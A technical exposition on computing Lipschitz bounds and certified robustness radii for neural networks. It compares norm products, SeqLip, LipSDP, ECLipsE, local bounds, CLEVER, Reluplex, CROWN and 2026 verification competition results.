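A residual block adds its input to the output of some inner layers φ, giving x + φ(x). Its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of φ. Multiplying these bounds across fifty blocks whose inner layers have a constant of 0.5 gives 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. The true constant may be far smaller, for example if φ(x) = −0.5x, in which case each block halves its input. For networks with other skip connections, Luo and colleagues prove that multiplying the constants along each route from input to output, then adding the results for all routes, gives an upper bound on the network's constant.

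### Why the product is loose

In the toy network, W₁ has norm 10 and W₂, the row (0.1, 1), has norm √1.01 ≈ 1.005. The product of the norms is about 10.05. At the input (2, −1), where the score is 1, the certified radius is 1/10.05 ≈ 0.0995, about a tenth of the true distance to failure.

The product would be exact only if W₁ mapped the change it enlarges most to the direction that W₂ enlarges most. Here the two directions are almost perpendicular. W₁ enlarges changes in x₁ most and passes them to the first ReLU, whose output W₂ multiplies by only 0.1.

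Scaman and Virmaux estimate the effect for wide layers whose strongest directions are random and much stronger than the rest. Even with the least favourable choice of active neurons, only about 1/π of the stretch passes through each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴ ≈ 97. Trained layers are not independent and often have several strong directions, so this is roughly the largest improvement to expect.

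The product can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Moving the factor 10 from the first layer to the second turns W₁ into the identity matrix and W₂ into (1, 1). The function is unchanged, but the product falls from 10.05 to √2.

The error usually compounds with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, analyse untrained networks with random weights and no biases. If the layers are wide enough, the true Lipschitz constant grows with the number K of hidden layers only as √(1 + ln K), up to a constant factor. Going from 1 to 10 hidden layers increases that expression by a factor of 1.8 but increases the norm product by a factor of about 11,600, because each of the nine added weight matrices has a norm of about 2.8.

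### The exact constant and SeqLip

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the Jacobian is W₂·D·W₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this Jacobian over all the activation patterns that some input produces. With 100 neurons, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with only two weight matrices. Their proof uses a network that adds up the outputs of its ReLUs. Its Jacobian is the sum of the rows of W₁ that belong to active neurons, so finding the constant means finding the set of rows with the longest sum. They choose W₁ so that every combination of active neurons occurs at some input. Finding the longest sum then amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known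 to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant for every network in time polynomial in the network's size, although it can still be easy to compute for individual networks.

Their own method, SeqLip, makes two simplifications that can only raise the bound. It allows every pattern of active neurons, including patterns that no input produces, and it treats each activation layer separately. To do so it factors each weight matrix as W = U·Σ·Vᵀ, the singular value decomposition, where Σ holds the singular values. Each inner matrix then contributes the square root of Σ to the activation layer on either side. The bound is the product, over the activation layers, of

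max over D of ‖Σ̃ₖ₊₁·Vₖ₊₁ᵀ·D·Uₖ·Σ̃ₖ‖,

where Σ̃ is √Σ for the inner matrices and Σ for the first and last. For two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the separation reduces the search from 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, to about two million.

The toy network has a single activation layer, so SeqLip does not need to split it. W₂·D·W₁ is the row (d₁, d₂), with each entry 0 or 1, and the four activation patterns give norms of 0, 1, 1 and √2. SeqLip returns the largest, √2. This is the exact Lipschitz constant, because both ReLUs are active wherever x₁ and x₂ are positive.

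Scaman and Virmaux tested deeper networks with 20 neurons per layer and two inputs. With so few inputs, a grid search can find a slope close to the steepest.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip improves on the product by a factor of almost 8 at ten layers, but it's still about 144 times the steepest slope found.

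For wider layers, SeqLip replaces the exhaustive search with a greedy one that improves the pattern step by step. This search can stop before it reaches the worst pattern, and the result is then too small. The error was at most 1% wherever it could be checked, but this doesn't prove that it stays that small for larger layers. On AlexNet, the greedy version gave 5.45 million, while the norm product for the same weights was 36.2 million. Of the two, only the norm product can support a certificate. SeqLip gives a true upper bound when the search is exhaustive, so later authors who say it doesn't are right only about the greedy version.

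### Multiplying matrices before taking norms

Some of the looseness disappears if the weight matrices are multiplied together first, because opposing effects can then cancel. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a short proof of a bound of this kind due to Combettes and Pesquet. Each D equals ½(I + Z), where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1 and so has a norm of at most 1. For one hidden layer this gives

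L ≤ ½‖W₂·W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

In the toy network, W₂·W₁ = (1, 1), so the bound is ½(1.41 + 10.05) ≈ 5.73. The formula has 2ᴷ terms for K hidden layers, so it suits shallow networks.

Pintore and Després also give a bound for ℓ∞, the norm that fits sensor limits, and it takes very little computation. They replace every weight with its absolute value, drop the biases and activations, and multiply the layers' matrices. The largest row sum of the resulting matrix bounds the ℓ∞ constant and never exceeds the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms. Passing a vector of ones through the absolute-value layers gives the row sums. In the toy network, (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) and then 0.1·10 + 1·1 = 2, which is exact, while the product of the ℓ∞ norms is 10 × 1.1 = 11. Absolute values remove any cancellation between positive and negative weights, so this bound too can become loose in deep networks.

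### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) take a different approach, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. They describe each neuron by a constraint and use a solver to find the smallest L that the constraints imply.

Suppose the input changes by δ. The inputs to the hidden neurons then change by p = W₁·δ, and their outputs change by some vector q. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so each qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ. Both cases, pᵢ positive and pᵢ negative, fit in one quadratic constraint:

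qᵢ·(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

The final output changes by W₂·q, and the goal is to show that ‖W₂·q‖² ≤ L²·‖δ‖². Give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. It is enough to find multipliers for which

L²·‖δ‖² − ‖W₂·q‖² ≥ 2·Σ λᵢ·qᵢ·(pᵢ − qᵢ) for every δ and every q.

Whenever δ and q come from the real network, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the left-hand side is too. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. Since p = W₁·δ, the condition is the matrix inequality

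```
[ −L²·I     W₁ᵀ·T          ]
[ T·W₁      W₂ᵀ·W₂ − 2·T   ]   ⪯ 0
```

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns L² and λᵢ appear in it only linearly. Minimising L² is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of problem for which solvers can find the global minimum. Deeper networks lead to a larger matrix of the same kind, and other activations need only a different slope range, such as 0 to 1/4 for the sigmoid.

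For the toy network the best multipliers are 0.02 and 2. With L² = 2, subtracting the right-hand side of the condition from the left leaves

2·(δ₁ − 0.1·q₁)² + 2·(δ₂ − q₂)² + (0.1·q₁ − q₂)².

A sum of squares is never negative, which proves L = √2, and the reader can check this by expanding the brackets. The radius at (2, −1) rises from 0.0995 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The multipliers tighten the bound, as moving the factor 10 between layers did earlier, but the solver finds them automatically.

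LipSDP still allows combinations of slopes that no input produces. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1. Its two neurons are never active together, but the constraints allow both slopes to be 1, so LipSDP can't return less than 2. In experiments on handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds that almost equal the true constant. They judged this by comparing the bounds with the norm of W_K ⋯ W₁, which they call a lower bound on the constant. But in the example above, that norm is 2, twice the true constant. A bound close to the norm is therefore close to the lowest value LipSDP's constraints allow, but it may still be well above the true constant.

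### The variant that was wrong

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. They presented LipSDP-Network as the most accurate, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample showing that its bound can be invalid.

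The extra multipliers assume that the difference between the changes in two neurons also obeys the slope limits. Suppose the input to one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 while the input to another rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, so under this assumption its output should rise by between 0 and 0.5 more. But the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The assumption fails because the slope limits apply to two points on one curve, while this comparison involves four points.

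Pauli and colleagues built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine and has a steepest slope of about 1. For this network, the faulty inequality can be satisfied with any positive L, however small, so it would certify any radius. The proof is valid when T is diagonal, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are unaffected. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restricts T to diagonal matrices for this reason. Older code may lack this restriction, so reusing it without checking could produce invalid certificates.

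### Splitting the problem by layer

Semidefinite programs become slow to solve as networks grow. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000 and 12 minutes for 3,000. They also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Like the norm product, this multiplication loosens the bound at each cut.

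A better split uses the fact that most blocks of the matrix are zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Their setting τ adds couplings between neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, warn that only τ = 0 is valid, because the other settings have the same error as LipSDP-Network.

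Xu and Sivaranjani go through the network one layer at a time. Starting from M₀ = I, they choose a diagonal matrix of multipliers Λᵢ for each hidden layer and compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ,

which must have only positive eigenvalues. After the last hidden layer, the bound is L² = ‖W_K·M_{K−1}⁻¹·W_Kᵀ‖. The split itself is exact. A little accuracy is lost because the method fixes each Λᵢ after looking only one layer ahead and never revises it.

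In the toy network this formula shows where the multipliers came from:

L² = 0.01/(λ₁ − 25·λ₁²) + 1/(λ₂ − ¼·λ₂²).

The denominators reach their maximum values of 0.01 and 1 at λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 2, which gives L² = 1 + 1 = 2. The faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer and computes it without a solver. Here it sets both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.02, which is the best value for the first neuron but too small for the second, so L² rises to 51.25.

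| Method | Bound on L in the toy network | Radius at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 10.05 | 0.0995 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 7.16 | 0.140 |
| Combettes–Pesquet | 5.73 | 0.174 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 5.55 | 0.180 |
| SeqLip, LipSDP-Neuron, ECLipsE | 1.41 | 0.707 |

Xu and Sivaranjani ran most of their comparisons on networks with random weights. With 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while the time for both ECLipsE versions grew linearly with depth. Their bounds were close to those of the corresponding LipSDP versions. At 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit with 300 neurons per layer, but ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 neurons per layer in under 16 seconds. The evidence is weaker for deep trained networks, because the trained networks in the study had only three layers, of 100 to 400 neurons. All the methods that finished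 on those networks gave similar bounds.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the approach to allow a separate slope range for each neuron and bounds for chosen inputs and outputs. The computation still grows in proportion to the network's depth. An engineer can bound how fast one physical output, such as a single stress in an airframe, changes without including the others. The separate slope ranges matter most when the inputs stay within a small region.

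### Choosing a method and recognising a useless bound

The reported run times suggest a rough order of choice.

| Network | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers of at most about 20 neurons | SeqLip with an exhaustive search |
| Few layers, up to about 3,000 neurons in all | LipSDP-Neuron |
| Many layers, each under about 300 neurons | ECLipsE |
| Many layers, up to about 1,000 neurons each | ECLipsE-Fast |
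| Large convolutional networks | Norm product, by the power method |

LipSDP-Neuron can easily handle the Airbus surrogate network, which has 165 hidden neurons. The semidefinite methods are least suited to convolutional networks because they treat each convolution as a dense layer, which makes the matrix enormous again. The norm product is worth computing in every case because it takes almost no computation. The smallest of several sound bounds is also sound, so it is safe to run more than one method and use the smallest result.

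Comparing a bound with the norm product also reveals failed calculations. When Xu and Sivaranjani tested LipDiff, a reformulation of LipSDP that runs on graphics processors, it returned values 10,000 to a million times the norm product for 50-layer networks. Values this large mean that the optimisation stopped far from its goal, so they give no information about the network.

A bound can also be too small. If the change in output divided by the distance between inputs exceeds the claimed bound for even one pair of inputs, the bound is wrong, regardless of the theorem used to derive it. Testing a few pairs of inputs on the cosine network would have shown that the LipSDP variant was faulty.

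Most useless bounds are sound but too large, so the certified radius is smaller than the sensor error or than one step of brightness in an image. The gap between the bound and the steepest slope found helps an engineer decide whether the problem is the bound or the network. In Scaman and Virmaux's four-layer network, SeqLip's bound of 21.5 is about three times the steepest slope found, so a perfect method could at most triple the radius. If that isn't enough, the network is too steep somewhere and needs retraining. In the ten-layer network the gap is a factor of 144, and a better method might give a large enough radius. A wide gap can also occur because the search missed steeper slopes. In the ten-layer network, simulated annealing, a form of randomised search, found a slope of only 5.77, a third of what the grid search found.

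Even the exact global constant can give too small a radius. In the toy network, the exact constant is √2, which gives a radius of 0.707, but the true distance is 1. The slope reaches √2 only where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and no such point lies within a distance of 1 of (2, −1).

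## Tighter bounds around one input

A local bound can exclude the steep region that limits the toy network's global certificate at (2, −1). Inside the ball of radius 1 around this input, x₁ lies between 1 and 3, so the first ReLU passes its input through. Similarly, x₂ lies between −2 and 0, so the second ReLU outputs zero. The Jacobian is therefore (1, 0) throughout the ball, so the local Lipschitz constant is 1. Dividing the score of 1 by this constant gives a certified radius of 1, which is the true distance to failure.

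In a larger network, some units can still switch inside the ball, so the calculation first identifies the units that cannot switch and then bounds the Jacobian over every possible setting of the others.

### Finding the units that cannot switch

The first step bounds the pre-activation of each unit, the number that enters its ReLU. In the first layer this is w·x + b, where w is the unit's row of weights and b is its bias. An ℓ2 change of size R in the input moves the pre-activation by at most R times the ℓ2 length of w. If each input coordinate can change by up to R, the pre-activation moves by at most R times the sum of the absolute weights. The first unit of the toy network has weights (10, 0) and a pre-activation of 20 at the original input, so within radius 1 its pre-activation stays between 10 and 30.

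Later layers can use interval arithmetic. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, take the upper limit of every term with a positive weight and the lower limit of every term with a negative weight. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example:

a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂), output = −2·ReLU(4a − 2b) + ReLU(2a + b).

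With x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, a lies between 0 and 7 and b between 0 and 18. Interval arithmetic then puts 4a − 2b between −36 and 28, 2a + b between 0 and 32, and the output between −56 and 32. The true output range is only −33 to about 18.9. No input can produce −56, because that would require a = 7 in one term and a = 0 in the other. Interval arithmetic includes it because it treats the two terms as independent, even though both depend on the same a.

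A unit is on throughout the ball if its lower limit is at least zero, and off if its upper limit is at most zero. Otherwise it is unsettled, and its slope can be 0 or 1. Loose intervals leave more units unsettled than necessary, but they never mark a unit that can switch as on or off.

### Bounding the Jacobian over the rest

The cheapest use of this information is to delete the units that are off. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, remove the row that feeds each such unit and the column that carries its output, then multiply the norms of the reduced matrices. If Eₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each unit in layer k that is off and a 1 for every other unit, the bound is

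L ≤ ‖W_K·E_{K−1}‖ · ‖E_{K−1}·W_{K−1}·E_{K−2}‖ ⋯ ‖E₁·W₁‖.

Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so this bound is never larger than the global norm product. In the toy network, within radius 1, the first matrix shrinks to the row (10, 0) and the second to the number 0.1. The product of their norms is 1, compared with 10.05 for the full matrices.

The reduced matrices depend on the input, so the power method has to run again for each input. To remove more units, Huang and colleagues also cap every ReLU at a learned maximum. A unit whose pre-activation stays above its cap has a constant output and can be deleted too. In networks trained to encourage this, they could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

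Units that are always on cannot be deleted to tighten the bound. Around the input (3, 3), both units of the toy network are on throughout the ball of radius 1, so the Jacobian is exactly (1, 1), with norm √2. But the reduced product is still 10.05 because neither unit can be deleted.

One remedy is to separate the known part of each slope from the unknown part. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, subtract a straight line from each activation and bound the remainder. For one hidden layer, let M be the diagonal matrix of the midpoints of the slope ranges, and H the diagonal matrix of their half-widths. Taking the midpoints as the slopes of the lines gives

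L ≤ ‖W₂·M·W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖H·W₁‖.

A unit that is on has midpoint 1 and half-width 0, and an unsettled ReLU has ½ for both. If every unit is settled, H is zero and the bound equals the norm of the Jacobian. If every unit is unsettled, the bound becomes the Combettes–Pesquet bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab developed the method for smooth activations, but this step uses only the limits on the slopes, so it also holds for ReLU.

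Fast-Lip and RecurJac bound the entries of the Jacobian instead. With one hidden layer, each entry is a sum with one term per hidden unit. A unit that is on contributes its full term, a unit that is off contributes zero, and an unsettled unit contributes anything from zero to its full term. Adding the smallest possible contributions gives a lower bound on the entry, and adding the largest gives an upper bound. The largest absolute value within each entry's bounds goes into a row, and the norm of that row bounds the slope. Deeper networks repeat the calculation layer by layer. Huang and colleagues describe Fast-Lip as a weaker special case of RecurJac, which is recursive.

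Bounding each entry of the gradient separately can combine slopes that never occur together. The gradient of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is (d₁ + d₂, d₂ − d₁), where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the two units. If both units are unsettled, the first entry can reach 2 and the second can reach 1 in absolute value, which gives a bound of √5 ≈ 2.24, but no choice of d₁ and d₂ produces a gradient longer than 2.

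On the toy network, the methods give the same bound within radius 1 of (2, −1) but different bounds within radius 1.5, where the second unit can switch on.

| Bound on the local constant | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product after deletion | 1 | 10.05 |
| Midpoints and half-widths | 1 | 1.62 |
| Entry by entry | 1 | 1.41 |
| Exact value | 1 | 1.41 |

### The radius ends at the edge of the ball

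Because a local constant holds only inside its ball, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the certified radius as

min( margin / L, R ),

where R is the radius of the ball, the margin compares the winning class with one rival, and L is the local constant of the difference between their scores. The smallest result over all rivals is the certified radius.

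Suppose a score is 3 and its slope is at most 1 within distance 1 of the input and at most 4 beyond it. Dividing the score by the inner slope bound gives 3, but the certificate holds only up to distance 1, where that bound applies. The score can fall by 1 over the first unit of distance and by the remaining 2 over the next half unit, so failure is possible at distance 1.5. An engineer who forgot the limit R would wrongly certify the input up to distance 3.

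Choosing R is a compromise because a small ball limits the certified radius directly, while a large one leaves more units unsettled, which raises L. In the toy network, a ball of radius 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.5, and a ball of radius 1 certifies 1. With a ball of radius 1.5, the exact constant certifies only 0.71, and the norm product after deletion only 0.0995. All of these results are sound, so the engineer can try several balls and keep the largest certified radius. Bisection works well for this search because L never decreases as R grows. The engineer tries a larger ball if the quotient exceeds R and a smaller one otherwise.

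The engineer can also combine several balls. In the example with slopes 1 and 4, a single ball certifies a radius of at most 1. But the path inequality adds up the slope along the way, so the engineer can use a slope of 1 for the first unit of distance and 4 only for the rest. This certifies a radius of 1.5, the distance at which failure first becomes possible.

### Exact local constants by integer programming

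Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unsettled ReLU gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, four linear constraints describe the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0, so a is also the slope of the unit. The Jacobian is built by multiplying these slopes by weights, layer by layer. Similar linear constraints can express each product of a 0-or-1 variable and a bounded number. The solver then maximises the norm of the Jacobian over all inputs in the region. The constant for ℓ∞ input changes fits this format best, because for a single score it is a sum of absolute values.

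The program considers only patterns that some input in the region produces, while SeqLip and LipSDP also allow impossible ones. The exception is when two kinks coincide. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the constraints allow both slopes to be 1 at x = 0, so the program, like LipSDP, returns a bound of 2 instead of 1, which is loose but still sound. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors require a special arrangement of kinks, which almost no choice of weights produces.

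The solver's running time depends mainly on the number of unsettled units. If only 20 units are unsettled in the ball, at most about a million patterns remain, however large the network. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid. Huang and colleagues say that integer programming typically suits only small networks that have already been trained, because the solver is hard to run in parallel or use during training.

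### Using curvature

For networks with smooth activations, an engineer can also use the rate at which the slope itself changes. Let g be the length of the gradient at x, and let K be a bound on the curvature, meaning the largest spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) in the ball. At distance t from x the slope is then at most g + K·t. Adding this up along a path of length r gives

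f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − g·r − ½·K·r².

The right-hand side reaches zero at

r = ( √(g² + 2·K·f(x)) − g ) / K.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derive this radius and again limit it to the ball in which K holds. For g = 1, K = 0.5 and a score of 1, the radius is (√2 − 1)/0.5 ≈ 0.83. Using the same values to compute a single Lipschitz constant gives a smaller radius. Within radius r that constant is 1 + 0.5r, and the largest r that satisfies r ≤ 1/(1 + 0.5r) is about 0.73. The curvature formula gives a larger radius because it bounds the slope separately at each point along the path, while the Lipschitz constant applies the steepest bound to the whole path.

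This advantage disappears at large distances, because the curvature term grows with r². Suppose the slope in this example also never exceeds 1.2. If the score is 10 instead of 1, the curvature formula certifies a radius of about 4.6, while the Lipschitz constant certifies 10/1.2 ≈ 8.3.

The certificate requires a proved bound on K. Sharifi and Fazlyab derive one from the weights and limits on the activation's first and second derivatives. For tanh, an S-shaped activation, the second derivative never exceeds 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77. They show that the resulting output bounds are tighter than plain Lipschitz bounds when the input region is small enough, and they split larger regions into pieces.

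The formula does not apply to ReLU networks, because their slope can jump at a kink and no finite K bounds the curvature there. Ignoring the kinks can produce a false certificate. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(10·(x − 0.5)) has slope 0 at x = 0 and curvature 0 everywhere except at its kink, x = 0.5. A program that checked the curvature only away from kinks would certify an unlimited radius around x = 0, but the score reaches zero at x = 0.6. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation makes the formula valid, but K grows near the old kinks as the approximation gets closer to ReLU.

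### Sampling gradients gives an estimate

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a robustness score for networks too large for the bounds available in 2018, such as image classifiers trained on ImageNet. It uses the radius formula min(margin/L, R) but estimates L by sampling. CLEVER draws batches of random points in the ball, computes the gradient at each point and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. The finite upper limit of this distribution is the estimate of L.

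The scores followed the same pattern as the distances at which strong attacks succeeded, and they can be computed without relying on any particular attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library that includes CLEVER, describes the score as an estimated lower bound on the input change needed to alter the classification. A reader could easily mistake this estimate for a certified radius.

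Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each input up to the next of 255 levels. An 8-bit image passes through unchanged, so the network still misclassifies any adversarial 8-bit image. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

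A staircase function has jumps, so it is not Lipschitz and falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps cover a millionth of the range of a single input, their slope is a million, but 20,000 random samples have about a 98% chance of missing all of them and measuring a slope of zero. Goodfellow adds that rounding in the computer can also hide gradients, for example when a sigmoid is so close to its limit that its slope rounds to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

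Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for designers who know how the network processes its input. Such a designer can substitute the gradients the network would have without the staircase, because the staircase's output is close to its input. CLEVER also uses the network's outputs before the softmax, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. They tested CLEVER with substitute gradients on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using 100 images. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 after they reduced the images to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither step produced the inflated score that Goodfellow had predicted for hidden gradients.

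This reply addresses the staircase but not the main objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about a masking layer may get reasonable estimates. But training can also create a steep region that nobody knows about, and a sample that misses it gives the same reassuring score. The largest sampled gradient norm is still useful as a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, to compare with a proved upper bound.

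Weng and colleagues' curvature results need the same caution, because they too relied on sampling to estimate K. On a seven-layer tanh network, the curvature formula gave the larger estimate for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. Successful attacks averaged 0.101 in size for the runner-up class and 0.264 for a random class. Both results fit the expectation that curvature helps most at short distances.

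### Bounding the output directly

A steep slope can reduce the radius that a Lipschitz certificate proves, even if that slope can only raise the score. At the input (3, −1), the toy network's score is 2, and the true distance to failure is 2. Any ball around this input with radius more than 1 contains points where the second unit is on, so the exact Lipschitz constant over the ball is √2, and no single ball certifies more than 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. But switching on the second unit only adds to the score. Within any distance below 2, x₁ stays above 1, so the first term of the score exceeds 1 and the second is at least 0, which keeps the score positive. Bounding the score directly therefore certifies the full distance of 2.

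*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made direct verification practical for neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. An earlier version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 neural networks replaced the table and needed less than 3 megabytes.

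Each ACAS Xu network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total compute five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

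Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, because simplex alone cannot represent a ReLU. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows mismatches between them, and repairs these one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off. The property holds if every case leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the constraints often settled all the others.

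Reluplex checked ten properties. Two required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex proved each of them on 42 networks. For another property, it found an input at which a network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a fault that simulations had also shown. The slowest property to check, about a distant and slower intruder, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more.

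Reluplex can also use bisection to find the smallest change to a given input that changes the network's advice. At one test point, it found a counterexample when each input value could change by up to 0.05 and proved that none existed for 0.025. Larger regions take longer to check because more units could be either active or inactive. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and 4 hours for 0.1.

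### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Most leading verifiers now start from a faster calculation called CROWN. For an unsettled unit whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unit's output with the lower line where its weight is positive and the upper line where its weight is negative. At the first layer, the result is a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over a box or ball is easy to compute. In the example of Marzari and colleagues, interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. CROWN with α = 0 gives −42 to 24.3, closer to the true range of −33 to 18.9, because it keeps track of which terms share an input.

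The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, with α = 0, the lower line bounds the score 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x from below by 0.5 − x. When x is between −1 and 1, this bound can fall to −0.5, so it doesn't prove that the score is positive. With α = 1, the x terms cancel, which proves that the score is at least 0.5. The α-CROWN method searches for the best values of α automatically.

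If no choice of lines is good enough, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, bounds each one and divides again wherever the bound is inconclusive. In the same example, dividing at x = 0 gives a score of 0.5 on one side and 0.5 − x on the other, which is at least 0.5 when x is negative. Marzari and colleagues explain that verifiers split either the input region or the unsettled ReLUs. Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each input creates 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image, so it is better to split ReLUs for images.

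### Results from 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques on graphics processors, won *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The ACAS Xu problems show how much verifiers have improved since Reluplex. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. Comparing its proofs with the winner's indicates how much splitting adds.

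| Problems | Total | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples it found | Unsolved by it | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Image classifiers trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |

The last two rows overstate the difficulty of verifying a typical image. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 set removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, and the last set deliberately includes many slow cases. Before the selection for the last row, α,β-CROWN had run on 60,000 properties of its six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 5% overall and on 14% for the worst network. On the bearing networks from Collins Aerospace, seven tools solved all 62 problems.

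Another set of problems gives direct evidence that unsettled units increase the computation needed for verification. A program called ReluSplitter adds unsettled units to a network without changing the function it computes, and this makes the same property harder to verify.

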